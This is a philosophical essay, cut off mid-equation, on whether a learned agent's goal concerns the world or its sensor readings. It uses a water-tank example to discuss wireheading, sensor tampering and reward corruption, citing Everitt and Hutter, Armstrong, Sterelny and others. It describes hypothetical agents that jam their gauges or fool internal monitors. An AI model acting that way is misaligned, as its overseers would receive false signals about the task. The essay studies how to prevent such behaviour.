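U assigns 0.92 to filling and 0.2 to jamming, which are the chances of a full tank after each action, as the derivation requires. Scoring the actions by the reading alone still gives 0.92 for filling but gives 1 for jamming.

The first and third histories end with the same reading, but U gives them different values because the third also contains the act of jamming the float. A goal over histories doesn't by itself lead an agent to tamper with its sensors, because the history records the tampering. But the record helps only if the agent understands it. If an agent moved an arm without knowing that the arm lifts the float, its history would include the movement, but its prior would not connect the movement with an unreliable gauge.

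The translation shows that we can write a goal about water in terms of histories, which an agent can store in memory. It doesn't show that the goal was never about water, or that all goals are about internal states. U was built from u together with a prior about water, valves and floats. Without these, U is just a long list of histories with a number next to each, and it would be hard to explain why jamming the float gets 0.2.

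### Distal and proximal

A goal about representations can also be translated into a goal about the world. A gauge is a physical object on a roof, its reading is a voltage in a wire, and the tank agent's estimate M is a pattern of charge in a memory chip. The state of the world should include these things, so "the gauge reads at least 90" describes the world just as "the tank is at least 90% full" does. A goal about readings is therefore a goal about a small part of the world near the agent.

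High W, high S and high M are all goals about the world, and we can write all of them as goals over histories, so "world versus representation" does not separate them. They differ in where their success conditions lie on the causal chain from the water to the valve, and "distal versus proximal" describes that difference better.

The float's height comes between the water level and the reading in the causal chain. A brick under the float satisfies the goals of a high float and a high reading, but not the goal of a full tank. Rewiring the sensor satisfies only the goal of a high reading. Interference at one point on the chain can satisfy only goals at that point or closer to the agent. Some goals are more distal than a full tank. If the goal is for water to come out of the taps, a full tank with a closed outlet doesn't achieve it.

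The terms "world-directed" and "representation-directed" are still useful names for the two ends of the chain, as long as readers remember that a sensor is also part of the world.

### A utility that ignores delusion, and one that rewards it

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) bases a theorem on this difference in location. It divides the state of the world into an inner state x and a delusion d. The inner state contains what the task is about, such as the positions of the pieces in the paper's chess example. The delusion is whatever the agent's sensors do to the incoming reward. It leaves the reward unchanged when the sensors work properly, and turns every reward into 1 when the agent has fixed its sensor at 1. The agent takes one action, and B is the probability it assigns to what follows.

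They call a utility function inner-state-based if changing d while x stays the same never changes the utility. For any such function, their Theorem 22 gives the value of an action a as

$$V(a)=\sum_{x,d}B(x,d\mid a)\,u(x)=\sum_x B(x\mid a)\,u(x)$$

The proof is the second equality, which holds because u doesn't depend on d. We can therefore add up the probabilities of all the delusions that might go with a given inner state, which removes d. Two actions that are equally likely to leave the tank full have equal value, whatever they do to the float, so the agent has no incentive to delude itself.

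Nor does it have any incentive to avoid delusion. If the agent could fill the tank and jam the float at no extra cost, the theorem would leave it indifferent between doing so and filling the tank alone. Over a longer run the agent would want a working gauge to tell it when to refill, which is much like the reason that Hibbard's agents have for keeping their eyes open, but a model with a single action leaves that out. (Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter that his utility functions differ in spirit from theirs. They reply that a similar argument seems to apply to both.)

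The theorem still holds approximately when its assumption does. If a change in delusion can alter the utility by at most ε, the agent can gain at most ε by deluding itself.

Their Example 23 shows why the utility has to ignore d. Let u′(x) be the reward that the inner state would properly earn, and define

$$u_{RL}(x,d)=d(u'(x))$$

This too is a utility over states of the world, because d is part of the state. But it is highest wherever d maps everything to 1, so an agent that maximises it will rig its own sensor. For the tank, u′ would be 1 when the water is at 90 or more, and $u_{RL}$ would be 1 when the gauge reads 90 or more. Everitt and Hutter conclude that a state-based utility does not guarantee against wireheading. The utility also has to depend on the right part of the world.

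Tampering can also return when the goal is about the inner state but the agent has to learn what the goal is. In another of their examples, a chess program gives a probability of 2/3 to the hypothesis that a loss is worth −1 and 1/3 to the hypothesis that a loss is worth +1. The program can lose on purpose and make its reward sensor always read 1. Only the second hypothesis predicts a reward of 1 for a loss, so the program will then give that hypothesis a probability of 1. If it scores plans by the goal it will have after this update, the plan is worth 1, while a neutral position is worth 0 under either hypothesis.

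Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to allow only actions for which the predicted probability of each reward matches the probability implied by the program's current beliefs about the goal. Under that rule a loss is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the program avoids it. They tested the rule in a simulation with 20 states, which combined five inner states with four kinds of delusion. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state whose sensor reported the top reward of 3. Under most settings, the rule left the restricted agent only states without delusion to choose from.

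### What the proofs take for granted

Designers have to divide the state into x and d and then define a utility on x. Everitt and Hutter warn that this may be very hard when designers can't read the agent's representation of the state, as with a neural network. Hibbard's designers have a related problem because they must define the utility before the agent has learned its model. They write a specification, such as "the variable that neither observation shows", and an algorithm then matches it to something in the learned model. Hibbard assumes that suitable algorithms exist but notes that the specification may match several variables or none, which would leave the goal without a referent.

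Hibbard (2013) grants in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the approach also needs an accurate model, but replies that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. In his example, he might shoot himself while drying his hair if he mistook the pistol on his table for a hair dryer. This is a reasonable point about models, but accuracy doesn't solve the problem of the tank, because an agent could model the water, the float and the gauge perfectly and still have a utility function that depends on the gauge.

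For a learned agent, training determines what the utility is attached to, rather than a person setting it by hand. While the sensors work properly, d(u′(x)) equals u′(x), so the agents of Theorem 22 and Example 23 earn the same reward, as do agents with the goals of high W and high S. The proofs describe what each agent would do once it could reach the float, but they don't determine which of the two the engineers have trained.

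The translation result assumes that the prior stays fixed. In the table, jamming the float is worth 0.2 because the agent's prior treats a jammed gauge as uninformative. If the agent could edit its prior to trust jammed gauges completely, the same history would be worth 1 under the edited prior. An agent that judges plans by how it will rate the results afterwards has a reason to make this edit, but one that judges plans by its present prior does not, just as the agent in the earlier table of plans had no reason to overwrite its estimate.

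In a 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter draw the corresponding distinction for rewards. An agent can add up the rewards it predicts it will receive, in which case any future with full reward is ideal, however the reward comes about. Or it can simulate possible futures and score them with its current reward function. The second method removes the incentive to corrupt the reward or the reward function, but not the incentive to corrupt the observations the function takes as input. They think this method probably requires an explicit world model. Many agents learn only how good each action is, and Everitt and Hutter know of no way to separate the simulation from the scoring in those agents.

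An agent that would never choose to change its own goal may still have it changed from outside. Hibbard proves that his agents won't rewrite their utility functions if they discount the future at a constant rate, modify themselves only for a strict improvement, and have programs that the environment can neither read nor write. A learning algorithm does write to a learned agent's program, which includes the weights that hold the world model, the estimate and the goal.

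The wider difficulty is that these models place the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents dualistic and contrasts them with agents made of the same kind of parts as everything else. The derivation of U relied on this separation by assuming that a policy picks actions from the history alone. If water from the tank could drip onto the agent's circuits and change its choices, those choices would carry information about the water that the observations don't contain, and the policy would no longer cancel.

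*Embedded Agency* also describes a deliberately crude design in which one part of an agent forms beliefs and a second part uses them to track how well that second part is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it may find that the easiest way to do well is to fool the first part. In the tank agent, the part that estimates the level passes M to the part that works the valve, and training shapes both parts at once.

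## World-directedness as robust tracking

Tracking could explain why a number in a trained network stands for the water level, but the idea needs an exact definition. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, offers one in *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*. By his definition, a variable X inside an agent is a symbol for a variable x outside it, in a set of environments E, if and only if knowing X lets one predict x well within E.

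Armstrong suggests measuring "well" by mutual information or conditional entropy. The entropy H(x) is the average uncertainty about x in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(x | X) is the uncertainty about x that remains, on average, once we know X. Mutual information is the difference between them:

$$I(X;x)=H(x)-H(x\mid X)$$

The mutual information between X and x is 0 when X gives no information about x, and H(x) when X determines x. It is symmetric, so we can compute it starting from whichever variable is easier to work with.

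The set E is there to make disagreements about understanding checkable. Without a stated E, one person usually describes circumstances in which a device's internal state matches the world, and another replies with circumstances in which it doesn't, as proof that the device never really understood. Both can be right about their own examples.

### A thermostat, a person and a robot

Armstrong's example is temperature. The thermostat's internal variable depends on the current in a wire from a thermometer. He compares it with the estimate of a person who badly wants to report the correct temperature and may use any instrument, and with that of an idealised superintelligent robot that has the same motive. (He also considers a person's bare feeling that it is hot. That does poorly almost everywhere, because fever, anger or having just come in from the cold can all affect it, even though the concept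 of temperature grew out of it.)

In a laboratory, the thermostat, the motivated person and the robot all track the temperature. Outside the laboratory, somebody may leave the thermometer in the sun. The person or the robot would move it into the shade, but the thermostat would just register a high temperature. If somebody swaps the wire for another one, the thermostat's variable no longer has anything to do with the temperature. In both cases, the variable still matches the current in the wire. Armstrong concludes that "current in the wire" describes what the thermostat measures much better than "temperature" does, although the two descriptions were equally good in the laboratory.

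Armstrong then adds an adversary. A fairly dim one can completely fool the thermostat, while people will generally protect their measurements. A very intelligent adversary could fool the person too, leaving only the robot's estimate matching the temperature. Armstrong distinguishes the two failures because the right information might let the person correct the estimate, but no information would make the thermostat behave correctly. The robot must also fail in some environments, because every computable agent does. A claim that X is a symbol for x is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the environments E.

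In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, Armstrong (2020) asks what an agent's symbols are grounded as, and in what contexts, rather than just whether they are grounded, meaning connected to the world. A symbol in the tank agent could be grounded as the water level over one set of environments and as the gauge reading over a wider one.

### The tank in bits

To see the description change, simplify the tank so that the level W is either full or empty, with equal odds. The float jams at "full" in 10% of cases, whatever the level, and otherwise works. Let S be the float's reading and X the agent's estimate, which is also either "full" or "empty". For a variable with two values, one of which has probability p, the entropy is

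$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Suppose first that the agent relies on the float alone, so X always equals S. The estimate is "full" whenever the tank is full, and also in a tenth of the cases where the tank is empty:

$$P(X=\text{full})=0.5+0.5\times 0.1=0.55,\qquad H(X)=H(0.55)\approx 0.993$$

If we know that the tank is full, we know that X is "full", so no uncertainty about X remains. If we know that the tank is empty, X is still "full" one time in ten, which leaves H(0.1) ≈ 0.469 bits. Half of the cases are of this second kind, so

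$$I(X;W)\approx 0.993-0.5\times 0.469\approx 0.76$$

The reading S determines the estimate X, so their mutual information equals X's full entropy of 0.99 bits. "The float reads full" is the better description of the estimate.

Now add a pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank. It also sticks at "full" in 10% of cases, independently of the float, and the agent's estimate is "full" only when both instruments read "full". Over an empty tank, this happens only when both have failed, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The estimate is therefore "full" with probability 0.505, which gives an entropy of almost exactly 1 bit, and

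$$I(X;W)\approx 1.000-0.5\times H(0.01)\approx 1.000-0.5\times 0.081\approx 0.96$$

The float's reading is now a worse guide to the estimate than before. When the float reads "empty", X is certainly "empty". But when it reads "full", which happens in 55% of cases, the pressure sensor sometimes overrules it, and X is "full" with probability 0.505/0.55 ≈ 0.918. That leaves H(0.918) ≈ 0.409 bits, so

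$$I(X;S)\approx 1.000-0.55\times 0.409\approx 0.78$$

| The estimate relies on | Bits shared with the level | Bits shared with the float's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The float alone | 0.76 | **0.99** |
| The float and the pressure sensor | **0.96** | 0.78 |

With the second instrument, the water level becomes the better description. This is because of how the estimate depends on the instruments, and because they sometimes fail in the set of environments, not because anyone relabelled anything inside the agent. If the instruments never failed, every figure in the table would be 1 bit, and we would have no reason to prefer either description.

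The result also depends on how the instruments fail and how the agent combines their readings. If frost always jams both at the same time, the pressure sensor adds nothing and the figures return to 0.76 and 0.99. If the agent estimated "full" whenever either instrument read "full", it would be wrong 19% of the time when the tank was empty, and its estimate would carry only 0.62 bits of information about the level, less than with the float alone.

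### Cockroaches, reed-warblers and cuckoos

Kim Sterelny drew a similar contrast for animals in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), which *The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett, 2015) describes in detail. Sterelny begins with what he calls a detection system, which registers one specific signal and produces one specific response. For example, hair cells on a cockroach's head respond to a gust of air and set it running. This system needs few resources, and it works because a gust so close to a cockroach often comes from a striking toad or a person trying to swat it.

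Animals with detection systems do well in what Sterelny calls a transparent environment, where the signals they can detect correspond simply and reliably to the things that matter to them. In a translucent environment, the correspondence is complicated. The environment may also be hostile, meaning that other creatures profit from sending false signals. For instance, male fireflies find mates by approaching their species' flash pattern, and some predators produce the same pattern to attract and eat them.

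Cuckoos deceive reed-warblers by laying eggs in their nests that closely resemble the warblers' own. No single feature is enough to tell whose egg it is. When deciding whether to reject an egg, reed-warblers respond to its size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has recently been near the nest. Sterelny calls this use of several cues robust tracking. For a learned agent, the same term can describe the result that matters, which is an internal state that continues to match an outside condition across a stated range of changed circumstances.

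Sterelny combines robust tracking with response breadth, which is the ability to respond to the same thing in more than one way. An animal that has registered a predator might flee, approach it, or carry on while watching it more closely. When an internal state tracks something robustly and isn't tied to a particular behaviour, Sterelny calls it a decoupled representation, and he regards such states as belief-like.

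The two-instrument tank agent is slightly closer to the reed-warbler than the cockroach is, because it tracks the level through two cues. But so far it can use the result in only one way.

### What counts as an error

The table left out a candidate, the two readings taken together. The estimate is "full" exactly when both instruments read "full", so it shares 1.00 bits of information with the pair and only 0.96 with the water. Adding instruments wouldn't change this ranking, because the water can affect X only through the instruments, so X can never share more information with the water than with the complete set of readings.

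In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián press this point against theories on which a mental state represents whatever it statistically depends on most. Their example is a brain region that most researchers take to represent faces. Activity there normally depends more closely on activity at an earlier stage of vision than on faces, so these theories imply that it represents another part of the brain. A statistical rule of this kind would bring back the conclusion that every state of the tank agent is about something close to the agent.

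Armstrong's definition avoids the result because it requires only that X predict x well, not that it predict x better than it predicts anything else. The drawback is that X can then be a symbol for both the level and the pair of readings.

Errors are harder to deal with. An estimate that only has to predict the level well can sometimes be wrong about it, as when both instruments stick over an empty tank, but this doesn't cover cases where mistakes outnumber successes. Artiga and Sebastián give the example of the dronefly, a harmless insect that predators avoid because it looks like a honeybee. If 40% of these insects are bees and 60% are droneflies, and each kind triggers a certain state in the predator's brain 60% of the time, then the insect is a dronefly in 60% of the cases where the state occurs. On the statistics alone, the state is a better sign of droneflies than of bees. But the state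 makes the predator avoid the insect, which would be hard to explain if it meant "harmless food". They also point out that it would be odd if killing some bees could change what the predator was thinking, as the statistics alone would imply.

The same thing can happen with the rooftop tank. If the tank is full only 10% of the time and the float jams at "full" half the time, then 82% of the agent's "full" estimates occur when the tank is empty (0.45 out of 0.55). The float-only agent hasn't changed, but its "full" state now mostly indicates an empty tank with a jammed float. If a state's content were whatever it best indicates, these estimates would count as correct detections of a jammed float rather than mistakes about water.

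Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, extends the problem to errors that never vary. A test can be reliable, giving the same person much the same score each time, even if it is not valid because it fails to measure what it is supposed to measure. She argues that a mental state could also be reliable without being valid. Suppose that objects have no colours, and that you see your car as red every time you look at it. You would always be wrong, but you could still find the car in a car park by looking for something red.

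The theories Mendelovici criticises hold that a state represents whatever it tracks in some favoured conditions, such as those in which it helps its owner to survive, or those in which it helped the owner's ancestors. This means the state can't be wrong in those conditions. But a consistent error can be as useful as the truth, so it will occur in those conditions too, where it counts as correct under these theories. Mendelovici objects that a theory of representation shouldn't rule out such errors in advance, though she doesn't argue in the paper that they really occur.

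Suppose the float arm is the wrong length, so that the gauge reads 90 when the tank is 80% full, both in training and afterwards. The agent's estimate may be ten points too high, or 90 may be its way of representing 80% full. Mutual information doesn't distinguish these two interpretations, because any one-to-one relabelling of the values leaves it unchanged. Even an estimate that was "empty" whenever the tank was full, and "full" whenever it was empty, would have as much mutual information with the level as one that was always right.

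Armstrong's remark about the person and the thermostat suggests a partial answer, which is to ask what would lead the agent to correct itself. If the tank agent is given a dipstick, revises its estimate when the dipstick and the gauge disagree, and afterwards trusts the gauge less, there is some reason to say that it was wrong about the water before. A predator that began to eat droneflies once it could tell them from bees had presumably been mistaking them for bees. This test applies however common the mistakes were, but it requires that the agent can get better evidence and use it. If every available instrument had the same ten-point fault, nothing would prompt a correction, and Mendelovici's objection would stand.

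Artiga and Sebastián suggest adding the notion of function, so that a state could correlate best with something proximal and still have the function of representing something distal. For a learned agent, the obvious source of functions is training. But the level and the reading never diverged in the tank's training, so something more is needed to determine which of them the agent's state has the function of representing.

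### Sterelny's doubts about preferences

Even a good account of what an agent's estimates are about might not carry over to its goals. Sterelny thought that his account of beliefs did not extend to preferences, by which he meant motivation based on representations of the external world. As Spurrett reports the argument, animals need robust tracking because their environment is full of misleading signals, but their own bodies are not. The parts of an organism have the same evolutionary interests and gain nothing by deceiving each other, so natural selection should make internal signals of need clean and trustworthy.

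An animal can then manage with drives, such as thirst, that register departures from a healthy internal state, and a built-in ranking that settles conflicts between them. Sterelny asks what an animal would gain by acting on preferences about drinks instead of the sensation of thirst. He thinks humans and perhaps a few other species have some real preferences, but that even in humans the change from drives to preferences is incomplete.

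If learned agents were like this, designers who want a full tank would have a problem. An agent could have very accurate beliefs about the water but be motivated by a simple internal signal, and it would work to satisfy that signal.

Spurrett replies that internal signals can mislead even when no part of the body has an interest in deceiving another. For example, artificial sweeteners set off receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. Spurrett also notes that the body senses temperature through separate receptors for cold and warmth, in a ratio of about 8 to 1 on the nose and 4 to 1 on the cheeks, and something has to combine their signals before they are much use. In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett (2018) adds that bodies aren't entirely harmonious, since the genes in one individual can have conflicting interests and large organisms are home to smaller ones with interests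 of their own.

Even perfect internal signals would often not determine what an animal should do. A dehydrated animal can drink or eat, because almost all food contains water. Waterholes and patches of food differ in how much time and energy they require and in the risk of meeting a predator. A fixed ranking of drives handles some of this, but it has the same rigidity that makes single-cue detection easy to exploit. Spurrett concludes that robust tracking is useful for motivation too.

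This answers Sterelny's argument, but it doesn't show that the resulting goals are about the world. Spurrett also thinks Sterelny was wrong about what preferences represent. He argues that they fundamentally represent actual or expected rewards, and that an agent represents the external world mainly through its beliefs. An agent could therefore become very good at tracking the expected returns on its actions without any goal beyond those returns. In the tank's training, the program computed the return from the gauge.

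Motivation can also exist without a world model. Spurrett, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, argues that preferences could have evolved before anything like belief, and cites model-free reinforcement learning as a kind of existence proof. A model-free program learns how good each action is in each situation by comparing predicted and actual rewards. It ends up with a ranking of actions but no model of what leads to what. Spurrett urges some caution about the example because designers often solve the problem of perception for the program. A chess program, for instance, normally receives the exact position of every piece, so it doesn't have to identify the pieces visually.

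Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, doubts that drives and preferences differ in kind. He separates a drive's target from the mechanism that switches the drive on and off. The two can coincide, as when a body both aims at a certain temperature and responds to departures from it. But hormones regulate the male sex drive, whose target is to fertilise a female's eggs, and lowering hormone levels would not satisfy that drive in the relevant sense. So even if an internal number turns the tank agent's filling routine on and off, a high value of that number need not be the agent's goal. Papineau identifies the target by what the drive is for, and applying this to a learned agent again raises the question of what its training was for.

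### Tracking without pursuit

An agent can track the water level very well and still have the goal of a high reading. It may even need to track the level to achieve that goal, because the reading normally follows the water, so the agent has to predict the level to predict the reading. If it intends to tamper with the float, it also benefits from knowing when the tank is running low.

The problem arises because a belief-like state, on Papineau's account, has no effects of its own. What it leads to depends on the motive it is combined with. An animal that sees a fruit tree will shelter under it when hot and climb it when hungry, but its recognition of the tree is the same in both cases. So the more belief-like an agent's estimate of the water is, the less we can learn about the agent's goal from the estimate alone.

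Three hypothetical agents all have the two-instrument estimate from before. The first opens the inlet valve when its estimate is "empty". The second jams the float at "full" when its estimate is "empty". The third opens a drain when its estimate is "full", perhaps because someone trained it to prepare tanks for cleaning. In this example, the valve, the drain and the jamming always work.

| Agent | Bits shared between its action and the starting level | Tank full afterwards | Float reads "full" afterwards |
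|---|---|---|---|
| Fills when the estimate is "empty" | 0.96 | 99.5% | 100% |
| Jams when the estimate is "empty" | 0.96 | 50% | 100% |
| Drains when the estimate is "full" | 0.96 | 0% | 10% |

The filler's and the float-jammer's estimates are identical and carry the same amount of information about the water. Their actions also carry the same amount of information, because each agent's action is just its estimate in another form. So it isn't enough to require that an agent's actions correlate with the water level, because the float-jammer's actions correlate with it as closely as the filler's do, yet the float-jammer leaves the building without water half the time.

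The second and third columns of figures are more informative. The filler ends with a full tank except in the 0.5% of cases where both instruments have stuck over an empty one. The jammer does nothing to raise the level. But both end with a full reading every time, so if filling the tank is the only way the filler has learned to raise the reading, its success doesn't show whether its goal is a full tank or a full reading.

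### An account that includes actions

The tracking account therefore needs an amendment. An agent has the goal of a full tank, relative to a stated set of perturbations, if two conditions hold across that set:

- Its estimates continue to match the level.
- Its actions serve to bring the level to the target and keep it there, even when another action would bring only the reading or the estimate to its target at a lower cost.

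Here a perturbation is a deliberate change to the water, the instruments or the agent's internal states. The second condition separates pursuit from tracking, and it applies whether the float reads too high or too low. If somebody drains the tank while the float is jammed at "full", and the pressure sensor detects the drop, the agent should open the valve. If somebody fills the tank but ties the float down so that it reads "empty", an agent that has checked the level should leave the valve shut. The filler in the table would meet the second condition if it filled the tank despite knowing that it could jam the float with less effort.

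In *True Believers*, Dennett similarly argues for considering both what a device senses and what it does. He notes that the control mechanism of a simple thermostat, attached to different equipment, could just as well regulate the amount of water in a tank or the speed of a train. It has so few connections to the world that little about it is specific to heat. Dennett then imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering occupants, an ear for complaints about the cold, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is chilly. He also gives it more to do, such as buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the same mechanism could do without reorganisation. The added behaviour makes it harder to mistake for anything but a system for keeping a room warm, since better senses alone would only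 make it a better thermometer.

The amended account also helps with some of the difficulties about error. Mutual information couldn't determine which value of the estimate meant "full", but the filler's behaviour can, since it stops filling at one value and not at the other. In the rare cases where both instruments stick over an empty tank and the filler does nothing, we can call its inaction a mistake, because it responds to the level wherever evidence about the level reaches it.

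The goal of the agent with the faulty float arm is less clear. It stops filling when the tank is 80% full. If it starts filling to 90% once it has a dipstick, its target was 90% and it had been wrong about the water level. If it still stops at 80% after learning about the fault, its goal was either a level of 80% or a reading of 90. Only a further perturbation, such as changing the length of the float arm, would distinguish the two.

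An agent can meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other, so a test has to check them separately. Arghal and colleagues do something similar with their grid-walking language model. They recover its internal map of the grid and compare its moves with both that map and the real layout. *MAP* (2026) focuses on behaviour. It moves target objects partway through a task and records whether the agent looks for them elsewhere.

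Whether an agent meets the two conditions depends on which perturbations are in the set. An agent that fills the tank correctly whenever the float jams may still prop the float up with a brick once it discovers that this works. We could then say that its goal was a full tank over the narrower set of perturbations and a full reading over the wider set that includes the brick, just as the thermostat measured temperature in the laboratory and current outside it. Even when the set is fixed, the two conditions may not identify a single goal. If the pressure at the bottom of the tank changes with the water level under every perturbation in the set, an agent that tracks the level also tracks the pressure.

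## Why tracking may not pick out one object

Anything that tracks a distant object does so by tracking things in between. When a worm crawls past a toad, light from the worm forms an image on the toad's retina, signals travel along the optic nerve, and midbrain cells called T5(2) cells become active. The toad then usually tries to catch the worm. The active cells seem to represent the worm, but they respond to it only by responding to the image, so it is unclear why they don't represent the image instead. Philosophers call this the distality problem.

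Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, separates the question of which object a state represents from disputes about which property of that object it represents. Philosophers disagree over whether the toad's cells signal a worm, an edible snack or a small, elongated, moving thing, but all three would describe whatever is in front of the toad. In the tank, the level and the pressure are two properties of the same water, while the gauge reading is a state of a different object. An agent with the goal of a certain pressure would still have a goal about the water, and putting a brick under the float wouldn't achieve it.

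### What the toad's cells are for

One family of answers appeals to biological function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, theories of this kind hold that what a state represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped earlier animals with hearts survive and reproduce. These theories allow for error because a system can fail to perform its function. A damaged heart still has the function of pumping even if it can't pump, and a perceptual system can fail in the same way.

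The philosopher Karen Neander proposed that a perceptual state represents whatever the system producing it has the function of responding to. In her sense, a system responds to a worm when the worm causes it to do something, and it matters which of the worm's properties is the cause. Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* gives the example of a toad's T5(2) cells, which are set off by a piece of cardboard with the right shape and movement but not by food with the wrong shape or movement. On Neander's theory, the cells therefore represent a small, elongated object moving in the direction of its length, and not food as such.

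This settles which property the cells represent but not the distality problem. The toad's ancestors caught worms by responding to light from worms, so natural selection favoured both responses, and Neander accepts that the visual system has both functions. She argues that the cells represent the prey because the system came to respond to the light as a means of responding to the prey, and not the other way round. She also puts the point in terms of information, saying that the image carries information about the worm but not vice versa.

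It is hard to say where this reasoning should stop. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, argues that Neander's theory does not solve the problem. In his example, as Garson recounts it, insects turn red when they eat potassium, and toads catch only the red ones because they need potassium in their diet. The colour is then a sign of the potassium, much as the image is a sign of the insect, so the same reasoning would imply that the toad's perceptual state represents the potassium, which no toad can see. Neander wanted perceptual states to represent visible surfaces, so for her the potassium is too far back in the causal chain.

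### Constancy

Schulte's own solution starts from perceptual constancy, the ability to register a stable feature of an object while the input from it varies. White paper looks white both in sunshine and in a dim room. Similarly, the toad's T5(2) cells respond to an elongated object 1 cm high whether its image on the retina covers 2° or 32°. For an object of that height, these angles correspond to distances of about 29 cm and less than 2 cm. On this view, the cells represent the object because an object of the right kind is present every time they respond, while the retinal image varies.

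Someone could still propose that the cells represent a long list of alternatives (this image, or that one, or a third), since some item on the list is always present. Schulte therefore adds a naturalness condition, which says that a state represents the most natural of its normal causes, roughly the one that takes the fewest "or"s to describe. If several causes are equally natural, an immediacy condition picks the nearest, which gives the red colour rather than the potassium.

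The tank agent could have a constancy of its own. Suppose its sensor drifts with temperature, so that when the tank is 90% full, the sensor reads 94 on a hot day and 87 on a cold one. If the agent also has a thermometer and has learned to correct for the drift, its estimate will be the same on both days even though the readings differ. Under Schulte's conditions, the estimate would be about the tank's level.

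Garson thinks the general approach is right but prefers an older version by the philosopher Fred Dretske. Constancy, as Garson understands it, works within a single sense, such as vision. Dretske's argument requires only that several different inputs lead to the same internal state. If a kangaroo rat enters the same state whether it sees or hears a rattlesnake, the state isn't about the sight, because the sound would also have produced it. It isn't about the sound for the same reason, so by elimination it is about the snake. Garson objects that Schulte relies on the same argument but gives no reason for restricting it to constancy, though he allows that Schulte may only have wanted to explain perception.

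Dretske held that a creature with a single detector has no determinate distal content. By his standard, if an agent has only a float, there is no fact about whether its estimate is about the water. The agent with a float and a pressure sensor is a mixed case, because it estimates "full" only when both instruments read "full". Either instrument alone can produce the estimate "empty", as with the rat. But "full" always follows the same pair of readings, so the pair is as good a candidate for what "full" is about as the water is. It would be odd if "empty" were about the water and "full" were about the instruments, so counting the routes to a state probably isn't enough to determine what the state is about.

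Dretske also had an answer to the long list. Some animals keep learning new signs of the same thing, as the rat might learn the snake's smell, so no fixed list covers everything that could trigger the state. Garson prefers this answer to the naturalness condition, which he considers ad hoc. However, it works only for agents that keep learning. If engineers freeze the tank agent's weights after training, and it has no other way to pick up new cues, the list of readings that produce "full" is fixed.

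### Whether the nearer cause ever varied

Balthazar points out that constancy solves the problem only for creatures with the right evolutionary history. A species might have eyes that can correct for changes in the light, but ancestors that lived where the light never changed. For those ancestors, objects of a given colour always sent the same light to the eye. Both the colour and that light were present on every occasion that led selection to favour the visual system, so they are equally good candidates for what the resulting state represents. The ability to correct makes no difference because it played no part in the selection. Even if the species later moves somewhere with changing light and the ability starts to work, the earlier selection still took place under constant light.

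Balthazar calls this an Invariant Proximal History. In a Variant Proximal History, the light changed, the visual system compensated, and only the colour was present every time. He considers the invariant case a minor objection to Schulte, who could modify the theory or accept the result. The objection is more serious for learned agents, because engineers can easily build a training environment in which the nearer cause never varies. The tank's training environment was of this kind, since the float always worked.

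His main objection is that a proximal candidate remains even when the light varies. Suppose two surfaces fill an animal's field of view, a white one that reflects all the light and a grey one that reflects half. Under light of intensity 6, they send 6 and 3 to the eye. If the light dims to 3, they send 3 and 1.5. A simple visual system could keep the white surface looking white by treating the brightest region as white, since the light from the white surface is the brightest both times. Being the brightest region is a property of the light at the eye, so it is proximal, and it was present whenever the white surface produced the right experience.

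Naturalness doesn't clearly help here. Being the brightest is a relation between regions, but this may not make it less natural than a surface's colour, which often depends on relations too. For example, an electron absorbs light of 2.2 electronvolts only if an empty orbital is exactly that far above it in energy. Balthazar concludes that we have no good reason to call the distal property more natural.

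The same objection applies to any system that achieves constancy by computing something from its inputs, because some property of those inputs is present whenever it succeeds. For the tank agent with the thermometer, the property is that the reading, corrected for temperature, is at least 90. To rule out such a property as the thing being tracked, we would have to look at the system's failures. For example, if the white surface gets light of intensity 3 and the grey one gets 9, they send 3 and 4.5 to the eye, and the grey one looks white. If such mistakes had harmed the animal's ancestors, one could argue that selection favoured responding to white surfaces rather than to bright regions. But that argument depends on the harm the mistakes did rather than on which cause was always present.

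### What training selects for

The preceding argument concerns evolution, and a tank agent did not evolve. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that training can also confer functions. Training preserves combinations of weights because of their effects, as natural selection does with traits. Not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. For example, a leak in a hose may persist because the fumes overcome anyone who comes to mend it, but the leak has no function. However, learning from feedback and natural selection both build complex systems that reliably bring about outcomes, which Butlin thinks justifies treating the two processes alike.

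Butlin also separates functions from goals. AlexNet, a network that labels images, has features with functions, but its labels don't affect which image comes next. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, makes the system choose outputs for what they lead to later, and Butlin says such systems have goals. They keep those goals after training stops, because the goals come from the system's past. His paper sets representation aside, so using his functions to decide what a goal is about is a step the paper doesn't take.

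In the tank example, that step eliminates one candidate, the agent's estimate, fairly quickly. The level and the reading both helped to cause the reward, but the estimate didn't, because the training program never checked it. A high estimate therefore seems to be a by-product of what training selected for, much as the heart's thumping is a by-product of pumping blood. So a training record can be evidence against a candidate even if that candidate always matched the others during training.

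This depends on the learning algorithm, however. Some algorithms, such as Monte Carlo control, simply average the total reward that followed each action, and for them the point holds. Q-learning works differently. It keeps a value Q for each action in each situation, which estimates the reward still to come, and after each action it adjusts that value in the direction of

$$R+\gamma\,Q(\text{next})-Q(\text{current})$$

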